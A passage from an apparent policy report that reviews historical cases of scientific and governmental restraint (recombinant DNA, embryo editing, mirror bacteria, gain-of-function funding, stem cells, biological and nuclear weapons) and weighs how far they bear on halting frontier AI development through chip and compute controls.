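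The weapons question was one of several that the meeting left out. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gave its purpose as reviewing scientific progress and dealing with "potential biohazards". According to the historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), the meeting also excluded the genetic alteration of human beings and possible abuses of the research, and focused "on the means, not the ends". The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reported that scholars who met decades later to reconsider Asilomar thought it had succeeded only because it was so narrow. That seems plausible, because biologists could agree about which laboratories were safe enough but would have had much more trouble agreeing about whether to alter human beings genetically.

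People who study the episode still disagree about what it proves. Berg and the biologist Maxine Singer, both organisers, looked back on it proudly in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), calling it the start of "an exceptional era for science" and for public discussion of science policy. In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues took the history of the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

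Susan Wright, a historian of genetic engineering whom Biosafety Now also quotes, considers Asilomar a political event. In her view, it was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and the organisers had to keep out the fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses. According to a critique posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the conference's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any particular rule.

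Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, fit neither account perfectly. On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do this research at all. A board of residents then met twice a week through the autumn, while the research was under threat of a complete ban. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the board demanded a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The city council made the board's rules law in February 1977. If the scientists had meant to keep outsiders away, they failed. Yet the outside interference did not ruin the field, since Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

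In March 1977, at the height of the controversy, Berg told an interviewer that speaking out had been "the right thing to do" at the time, but he would not say whether he would do it again, according to Distillations. From 1978 NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages as evidence of safety accumulated, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to ordinary laboratories. The accidents biologists had feared did not happen. This suggests they had overestimated the danger, but they could not have known that in 1974, and the delay was short.

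### Heritable human gene editing

A change to the DNA of an early embryo, including any mistake, can pass to that person's children and every later generation, and none of the people affected could consent. Editing embryos had been mostly theoretical, but after 2012 CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing cheap and fairly precise. In 2015 Chinese researchers reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. By then the line between basic research and clinical use had "virtually disappeared", according to the Genetic Literacy Project.

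That December the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Scientists could continue to edit embryos in the laboratory. The statement was not binding, and there were no inspectors or penalties to enforce it.

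The 2015 statement held for less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, partly because doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing on HIV. Several American researchers had known about his plans beforehand. Some had objected privately, but none had spoken out publicly, and the statement had not given them anyone to report to.

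In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. China had only weak regulations on embryo editing when he did the work, and later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. So the scientists' norm did not stop him, and the state punished him after the children were born.

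In March 2019, *Nature* published a call by 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries for a worldwide moratorium on such births. Berg, by then 92, was one of them. They proposed an initial ban of perhaps five years, after which any country could permit a specific use if it gave public notice, consulted widely and found broad support at home. They thought governments could commit to this voluntarily, so they didn't propose a treaty. No global moratorium followed. Some prominent researchers preferred to set technical standards that a future clinical trial would have to meet, and the organisers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong days after He's announcement, had already called for a "translational pathway" towards trials. Critics could fairly complain that scientists were now discussing how to do it rather than whether they should.

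National laws are now the main barrier to pregnancies from edited embryos. Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who signed the *Nature* appeal, surveyed these laws with colleagues in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited such pregnancies, a few with exceptions, and that no country explicitly allowed them. In the United States, Congress attaches a clause to the annual budget that prevents the drug regulator from considering an application. The clause doesn't apply to privately funded laboratory research.

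In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced nearly $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, and at least two other start-ups entered the field. The same year, the main professional societies for gene and cell therapy and an industry alliance asked for a ten-year moratorium. The alliance's companies treat existing patients and have a lot to lose from a scandal over edited babies. The start-ups have an incentive to go ahead, and can look for a country with looser rules.

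### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Living things use only one form to build their DNA and almost only one to build their proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it. The predators and viruses that keep natural bacteria in check might fail to detect it too. Infections could then kill people, animals and plants on an unprecedented scale.

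In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a long technical report. A viable mirror microbe was probably at least a decade away, but they recommended that "research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted", as GMWatch quotes them, unless compelling evidence emerged that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders to rule out supporting such research. Their recommendations did not cover individual mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

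Some of the authors were giving up their own projects. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell until she studied the risks in detail. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the group did not believe anyone was still trying to create mirror bacteria. Several American funders have since confirmed that they won't pay for such work, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, according to Particle News' *scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. The article contrasts Sloan with the US National Science Foundation, which awarded two related grants worth nearly $4 million. The contrast is misleading because those grants date from 2019, five years before the warning.

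The agreement has lasted almost two years, and nobody is known to have broken it. This is weak evidence that it works, since nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in that time anyway. It will be properly tested only when chemists have built most of the components for other reasons and only the last few steps remain. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, to prepare for stronger government action. It also acknowledged that regulating the technologies that lead towards mirror life will take more discussion, which is the Collingridge dilemma again, although the warning is unusually clear in this case.

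The researchers don't want to rely on goodwill. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who co-wrote the report, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree" on how to proceed. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, has called for laws against creating mirror organisms. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to start on legislation and treaties now, because both take so long, and treats countermeasures as a limited fallback.

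### What voluntary agreement depends on

Scientists can reach an agreement much more easily when few people can do the work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" worked on recombinant DNA at the time of Asilomar. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting succeeding again. But small numbers do not guarantee agreement. In March 1939, only the groups in New York and Paris were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and they failed to agree. The 1940 censorship covered the whole United States and worked, because France was collapsing, Breit could act through the National Academy, and almost every important American physics paper went through one journal.

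It also matters how much scientists lose by stopping. Breit promised authors that he would eventually publish their papers with the original dates, so they lost little credit. Berg asked for a delay in a few experiments, and Asilomar then gave researchers a way to resume them. Restraint was harder where money was at stake. Joliot worried about funding for nuclear power, and the San Francisco group was racing for insulin. Mirror bacteria have no product close to market, so researchers lose little by giving them up in 2026. For the same reason, the present consensus is weak evidence of how people would behave if there were a fortune to be made.

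The damage one scientist can do by defying a voluntary agreement varies widely. Joliot ended the first fission agreement by himself, because once he published his number, everyone had it and the others gained nothing by withholding theirs. He Jiankui broke a much more widely accepted norm when he altered the genes of three children, but no one else was forced to follow him, and China tightened its law. A voluntary agreement can survive a violation like his. A mirror bacterium that escaped could multiply without further help, so an agreement not to make one would have to hold in every capable laboratory indefinitely.

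## Have governments managed to stop research?

Governments have powers that Szilard and Berg lacked. They can withhold grants, negotiate treaties, send in inspectors and imprison people. The United States, for instance, no longer relies only on biologists' voluntary restraint to prevent the creation of mirror life. Its July 2026 policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal money may not support.

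A government can usually slow research that it funds. It has more trouble slowing research funded by others, and the most trouble with other governments, which can sign a ban and continue in secret. Even a ban that works may also stop research that nobody wanted to lose.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, reported that they had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Supporters of such work wanted to know whether a pandemic strain could arise in nature. Critics feared that the virus would leak or that someone would copy the experiments to do harm.

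The teams had already sent papers to *Science* and *Nature* when American officials asked an advisory board on biosecurity to read them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the board had no legal power over the journals. It first advised them to leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it considered revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both papers came out in full that year, so the attempt to limit publication lasted only a few months.

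Meanwhile the researchers had stopped voluntarily. In January 2012 the leaders of the two teams and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They kept extending the pause until three leading flu researchers called for work to resume because the conditions for resuming existed "in some countries". The pause ended after a year, and a month later NIH issued its rules for funding such experiments.

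The US government did not impose its own stop until 2014, after its laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. That October, the White House froze federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The freeze covered 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10 case by case, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The other 11 stayed on hold for up to three years and two months.

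The freeze even delayed flu studies in Rotterdam that Ron Fouchier, the leader of the Dutch ferret team, already had approval to do. But it didn't cover laboratories with another source of money. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who opposed the experiments, wanted the government to extend the freeze to privately funded work, but it never did. When the health department ended the freeze in December 2017, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said he didn't see the new rules as "a particularly significant change".

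Under those rules, health department officials had to review any project likely to create a pathogen that was both highly contagious and highly virulent in people. A project could pass only if the pathogen was a "credible source" of a future pandemic. Studying a germ that would never appear outside a laboratory protects nobody, and any outbreak of it could start only there. Applicants also had to show that no safer method would work equally well. Lipsitch considered this a loophole, because some questions cannot be answered safely by any method.

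The officials reviewed four projects in seven years. They approved two with changes, allowed only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the last. Four is suspiciously few, given that 63 of 361 respondents to a survey of biosafety staff said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same place, but Epstein still thinks the answers point to "many tens of institutions". Either the staff misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the health department doesn't reveal how many projects involve these pathogens. Federal auditors complained about this in GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

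The definition also caused a bitter argument over research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH had paid for work there that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. It decided that the funding freeze did not apply, on condition that the institute stop and report back if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, denied it. Paul was using the term for any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci was using it for work that required the special review. NIH maintains that the viruses in this project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it, and there is no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. The dispute shows that the effect of a restriction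 depends heavily on the officials who decide which projects it covers.

President Donald Trump then imposed a much blunter restriction. An executive order of May 5, 2025 paused dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. Two days later, NIH dropped the 2024 rules and stopped accepting new applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*. In June, NIH ended support for projects in certain foreign countries, suspended all other projects that met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and refused to consider exceptions. By contrast, nearly half of the projects frozen in 2014 eventually received exceptions.

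The September deadline passed without a policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology. But many of the suspended grants concerned tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and NIH had flagged another 172 for possible suspension in a letter. In a letter from ASM (2025), the main American society of microbiologists, 40 organisations protested that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying useful work could do great harm. If both complaints are right, the order stopped useful research while some risky research continued.

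The new policy came in July 2026, more than ten months late. Its independent review board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their projects fall outside the rules. Institutions that take federal money must also report annually on any privately funded work of this kind, so officials at least learn about research they can't stop.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency could write detailed guidance, which was due November 17. No guidance seems to have appeared by early December. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a strategist at the microbiologists' society said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw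 Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for years, thought the policy might turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

So control of federal funding let the government delay these experiments, but gave it no reliable way to identify the dangerous ones. It's hard to say how much the delays improved safety. As far as anyone knows, no pandemic has come from the projects that officials allowed, but the risk in any one year was probably small, so a few years without one would be likely whether or not there was a freeze.

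### Embryonic stem cells

Economists have measured the effect of a funding limit more carefully in embryonic stem cell research. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and a line is a stock of them that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Starting a new line meant destroying a human embryo a few days old, and Bush did not want taxpayers' money to encourage that.

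The research remained legal, but only about 20 of the approved lines proved usable, and a laboratory that also worked on newer lines had to keep that work separate from anything funded by a federal grant.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated how much the limit reduced American research. Nobody can observe how much research Americans would have done without it, so they relied on comparisons. They counted the later papers that cited the field's founding papers, separating American authors from foreign ones, and did the same for comparable work that the policy did not affect.

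Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of American papers building on the comparison work doubled after 2001, while the number building on the stem cell work grew by only 25%. American stem cell research would then be at 62.5% of its expected level (1.25 ÷ 2), a shortfall of 37.5%. Foreign papers provide a check, because a general loss of interest in stem cells would reduce their number too.

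The actual shortfall was 35 to 40%. Most of it arose between 2001 and 2003, and then American researchers began to catch up. The recovery came mainly from elite American institutions and from Americans who collaborated with scientists abroad. Elite institutions could find other money. In 2004 a Harvard team used private funds to create 17 new stem cell lines, which it shared with other researchers. The same year, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in their state.

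The limit therefore slowed American research for a few years and moved some of it to richer universities and into international partnerships, but it didn't stop the field. This is roughly what one would expect when a government withdraws its funding from work that stays legal and that other people badly want done.

If stem cell research would have grown more slowly than the comparison fields anyway, the policy did less harm than the estimate suggests. Citations also can't show whether the policy delayed any treatments. Supporters of the limit could point out that in 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, which avoided the ethical problem. But Yamanaka built on what others had learned from embryonic cells, so his success hardly shows that research on them was unnecessary.

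President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009, but part of it has since returned in another form. NIH keeps a registry of the stem cell lines that federal grants may support. *Recent NIH Policy Actions of Interest* (Seger, 2026) reports that NIH paused new submissions to the registry in early 2026. While the pause lasts, no lines can be added, much as none could be after Bush's cut-off date.

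### Biological weapons

Bush limited only what his own government would pay for. A ban on weapons research has to bind other countries too, and they have reasons to hide what they are doing.

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme and limited the military to defensive research, and early the next year he extended the ban to toxins. Germs were unreliable on a battlefield, the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly have helped poorer enemies. The military destroyed its stocks. Part of its main biological laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre. Work on vaccines and other defences continued, so the country probably lost little useful science.

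No outside inspector checked whether agencies obeyed the president's order. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officers had defied it by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now 189 countries, may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The convention doesn't mention research, and whether work on most germs is allowed depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, though the first steps look much the same. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

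The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, and then expanded its own programme. To hide the work better, it set up an organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked at its dozens of sites on weapons that used the agents of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg disease.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, 17 years after his country had signed the convention. President Boris Yeltsin admitted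 the violation in 1992. American and British experts visited some civilian sites after that, but Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to them.

The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which was mostly keeping its word. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really stopped. They were wrong, but the United States had no convincing way to prove that it had stopped. A ban without verification therefore leaves honest members exposed and gives suspicious members an excuse to cheat. The convention did not cause the Soviet programme, which was decades old, but nothing in it could have reassured a Soviet official who wanted to shut the programme down.

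Inspections would have helped, though perhaps less than hoped. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far wider powers in Iraq than any country accepts in peacetime, but they still needed four years to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. A biological weapons plant needs little space, and its equipment could also make vaccines or animal feed. The United States made a similar argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, saying that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories.

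A ban can do some good even if nobody can verify compliance. No government now admits to having biological weapons, and one that wanted them would have to hide its laboratories, mislead its allies and worry about defectors, which would make its programme slower and more expensive. But the Biological Weapons Convention mainly restrains governments that see little value in the weapons or fear exposure, and it can't be relied on to stop a government determined to have them.

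### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Under the Baruch Plan, named after the American delegate, an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would hand over its weapons only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Either way, one side would have had to make itself vulnerable and trust the other to do its part later.

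*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects scholars' explanations for the plan's failure. Some scholars blame rising Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and states' unwillingness to give up so much authority. Others emphasise that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion had some basis, because Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had built a bomb, while the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to build one. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

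Governments then tried a less ambitious approach, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian plants.

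According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this account, the treaty protected the two strongest countries' lead, whereas the Baruch Plan would have asked them to give up the weapons.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that only ten countries have ever acquired them, and that one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty at the time and had good reason to emphasize the worst case, so the gap between his forecast and the outcome doesn't measure what treaties achieved.

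The number of abandoned programmes is better evidence. Countries have undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. If the total includes all nine and no other programme is still running, countries abandoned 71% to 76% of the programmes. Counting programmes that governments only considered inflates this figure, but several countries went much further before they stopped.

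| Country | What it gave up | Main explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Advanced weapons research, in the 1960s | Cost, public opposition, and a belief that the West would help in a war |
| South Korea | A secret programme, in the 1970s | American threats to withdraw military protection |
| Taiwan | Secret work, in the 1970s and again in 1988 | American pressure, the second time after a Taiwanese scientist informed the CIA |
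| Argentina and Brazil | Rival programmes, by the early 1990s | Return to civilian rule, better relations, and inspections of each other's plants |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, around 1990 | Fewer military threats, political change at home, and a wish to end its isolation |
| Iraq | A large secret programme, in 1991 | Defeat in war, followed by UN inspections |
| Libya | Equipment bought on the black market, in 2003 | Sanctions, exposure, and a deal with the United States and Britain |

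Scholars disagree about which of these causes matters most. Those who stress security point to South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection and could not risk losing it. Others think domestic politics matters most, because leaders who want foreign trade and investment have more to lose by building a bomb than leaders who prefer isolation. On both accounts, the treaty matters less than its supporters might like, because a government that has already decided against nuclear weapons gives up little by signing. But inspections let that government prove its decision to its neighbours. Argentina and Brazil would probably have found it harder to stop if neither could have inspected the other's plants.

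Verfassungsblog warns against dismissing such cases by assuming afterwards that the weapon never would have worked or that nobody really wanted it. It argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties far better than projects that nobody finished. The physicist Edward Teller, for instance, proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. Still, states abandoned some projects because of cost and doubts about their usefulness, and those projects are weak evidence that a state would give up something it urgently wanted.

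Some states that urgently wanted nuclear weapons got them. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Military force has also had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the sites Iraq had declared and missed most of what it was doing elsewhere. After the 1991 war exposed the programme, the agency asked its members for wider rights to visit undeclared sites, and many have since granted them.

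The non-proliferation system probably did less harm to useful research than the biology restrictions did, because it offered countries civilian technology in exchange for restraint. But Vermeer judges that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared nuclear knowledge for peaceful use, likely sped up the spread of weapons, though it also produced important parts of the later control system. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightening their rules on sales, including sales to countries that only wanted electricity.

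## What made restraint work, and does AI share those features?

Governments find it hard to give up a weapon that a rival might keep. But people have also held back from civilian technologies that promised enormous benefits, often with no treaty and no enemy. Comparing the civilian and military cases shows which conditions make restraint easier, and AI meets only some of them.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

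AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. One concerns solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion. No country has tried it, and campaigners and climate scientists have stopped even small experiments.

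Nuclear power got much further before it met resistance. Italy banned it completely, and in the United States safety rules have raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. In some countries, such restrictions each year cost tens of billions of dollars and cause thousands of deaths, partly because the alternative is often coal.

The last case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. These trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers ran the first one for COVID-19 only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

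These estimates are all rough, and the geoengineering figure depends on the method working at full scale without serious side effects, which nobody has tested. Even so, the sums are large enough to make the restraint surprising.

AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially norms against breaking an enforceable rule. If a drug company had infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator, a fine would have hurt it less than the reaction of other researchers, who might have refused to work with it. The company might not have survived. Scientists have the most influence while a field is new and small, but a norm that depends on a few people can also end abruptly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

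Regulators have their own reasons to say no. People blame officials for approving something that goes wrong but give them little credit when an approval goes well, and hardly anyone notices when a useful product never appears. Officials with these incentives can hold out against a technology worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because none of that money would go to them.

Past disasters also matter, though it's hard to say how much. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. These events may have caused the opposition, or they may just be the most memorable examples for people who would have objected anyway. No one can predict what lesson the public will draw, either. Many people took Chernobyl as a reason to give up nuclear power, although it was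 a good argument for building safer reactors.

Once restraint begins, it can reinforce itself. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a steady fraction, as usually happens with new technologies. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged further building. Geoengineering is stuck in a similar way, because its opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe but also oppose the experiments needed to show this.

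These cases are weak evidence that people can resist a strong temptation, because those who held back may have given up little profit. A vaccine that arrives a month early saves lives, but its maker may sell about the same number of doses. Cleaner air benefits everyone who breathes it, but the owner of a nuclear plant can't charge them for it. AI Impacts can't tell whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the main reason to doubt its own conclusion. It is much easier to forgo a benefit to the public than a large profit of one's own, and AI companies can charge for what they make. Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI when the summary appeared.

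### Technologies that people forgot

Three cases are also very few. Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who wrote the Verfassungsblog essay on abandoned nuclear programmes, collected dozens more, some of which are long delays. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733.

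In other cases, people began or planned a project and then dropped it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Treaties ended the military weather control of the Vietnam era. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft and a plan to keep half a billion copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals.

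Maas thinks even this list is too short, because people tend to forget projects that nobody finished. Suppose engineers seriously propose 100 dangerous technologies, build 60 and drop 40. If people later remember all 60 but only 10 of the 40, restraint will seem to have happened 14% of the time (10 ÷ 70) instead of 40%.

But perhaps many of the dropped projects would never have worked. If 30 of the 40 would have failed, people gave up only 10 of 70 workable technologies, and the rate falls back to 14%. The two errors bias the rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

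Maas replies that people had other motives, including diplomatic bargaining, rivalry between agencies, and in a few cases real concern about the risks. That is true, but many entries on the list still look easy to give up. Long-range missiles did most of what a nuclear-powered bomber could have done, and communications satellites made the copper needles unnecessary. The list is good evidence that restraint is more common than people remember, but weaker evidence that countries give up what they urgently want.

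One entry concerns AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. A single institution controlled the programme, the payoff was distant and uncertain, and there was little to sell along the way. Maas says these features, along with public aversion, made it easier for a country to stop by itself. In 2022 he already thought AI had them only weakly or not at all.

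### How AI compares

The table shows how AI compares on six conditions that helped restraint succeed in earlier cases. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

| Condition | Where it helped | AI in December 2026 | Favours restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A small number of companies can train a frontier model, but many people can run or alter a published one | For training, yes; for use, no |
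| Visible work | Nuclear missiles, which inspectors could count | Big data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily see what the chips are doing | Partly |
| A scarce input | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips from a few factories | Yes |
| No profit along the way | Nuclear weapons programmes, which earn nothing | Companies sell each model while they develop the next | No |
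| Public opposition | Nuclear power in Italy | Organised calls for a ban, but wide everyday use | Partly |
| Tolerance for a single failure | Nuclear non-proliferation, which continued after more countries got the bomb | One dangerous model could affect every country | For the worst risks, no |

Some conditions matter much more than others, so counting the yeses and noes would be misleading. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so preventing half of them removes about half the danger. But AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even the record on nuclear weapons would not be good enough. Countries abandoned about three-quarters of their weapons programmes, but the remaining quarter produced nine nuclear powers.

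This also limits how much local norms can achieve. Italy can do without nuclear plants whatever France decides, but a country that gives up dangerous AI remains exposed to a model built elsewhere. For more ordinary harms such as deepfakes, partial restraint is still worthwhile because one failure is not a disaster.

Public support for a halt could grow or shrink. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a draft treaty to work out what such a prohibition would involve. But the more people rely on AI at work and at home, the more they would lose from a halt,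 and AI companies can spend heavily on lobbying against one.

### Why chips are the proposed control point

AI most resembles nuclear technology in needing a scarce input. Developers need algorithms, data and compute (chips and the time they spend computing). Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool. Vermeer found that governments control physical things far more easily than ideas and software, and that effective control systems concentrate on the physical things. He thinks a nuclear-style system could suit AI if dangerous models need substantial resources and physical assets that authorities can monitor. If small groups could make such models cheaply, genetic engineering would be a closer comparison.

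Training a frontier model can currently take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. A few factories make nearly all of the best chips, and they depend on a few suppliers for their most advanced machines and memory.

The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Readers can assess the proposals without accepting that forecast. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans for a halt and finds that all of them depend on controlling compute.

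The plans differ in how much trust they need. One would stop the production of new AI chips. Rivals could confirm this fairly easily from satellite pictures and electricity use, but existing chips would keep running. Under another plan, each country would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that looked too dangerous. That needs no treaty, but a mistaken suspicion could start a conflict.

### How a training limit would work

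The MIRI treaty would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one basic arithmetic step. They estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, then allowing for the time the chips spend waiting for data.

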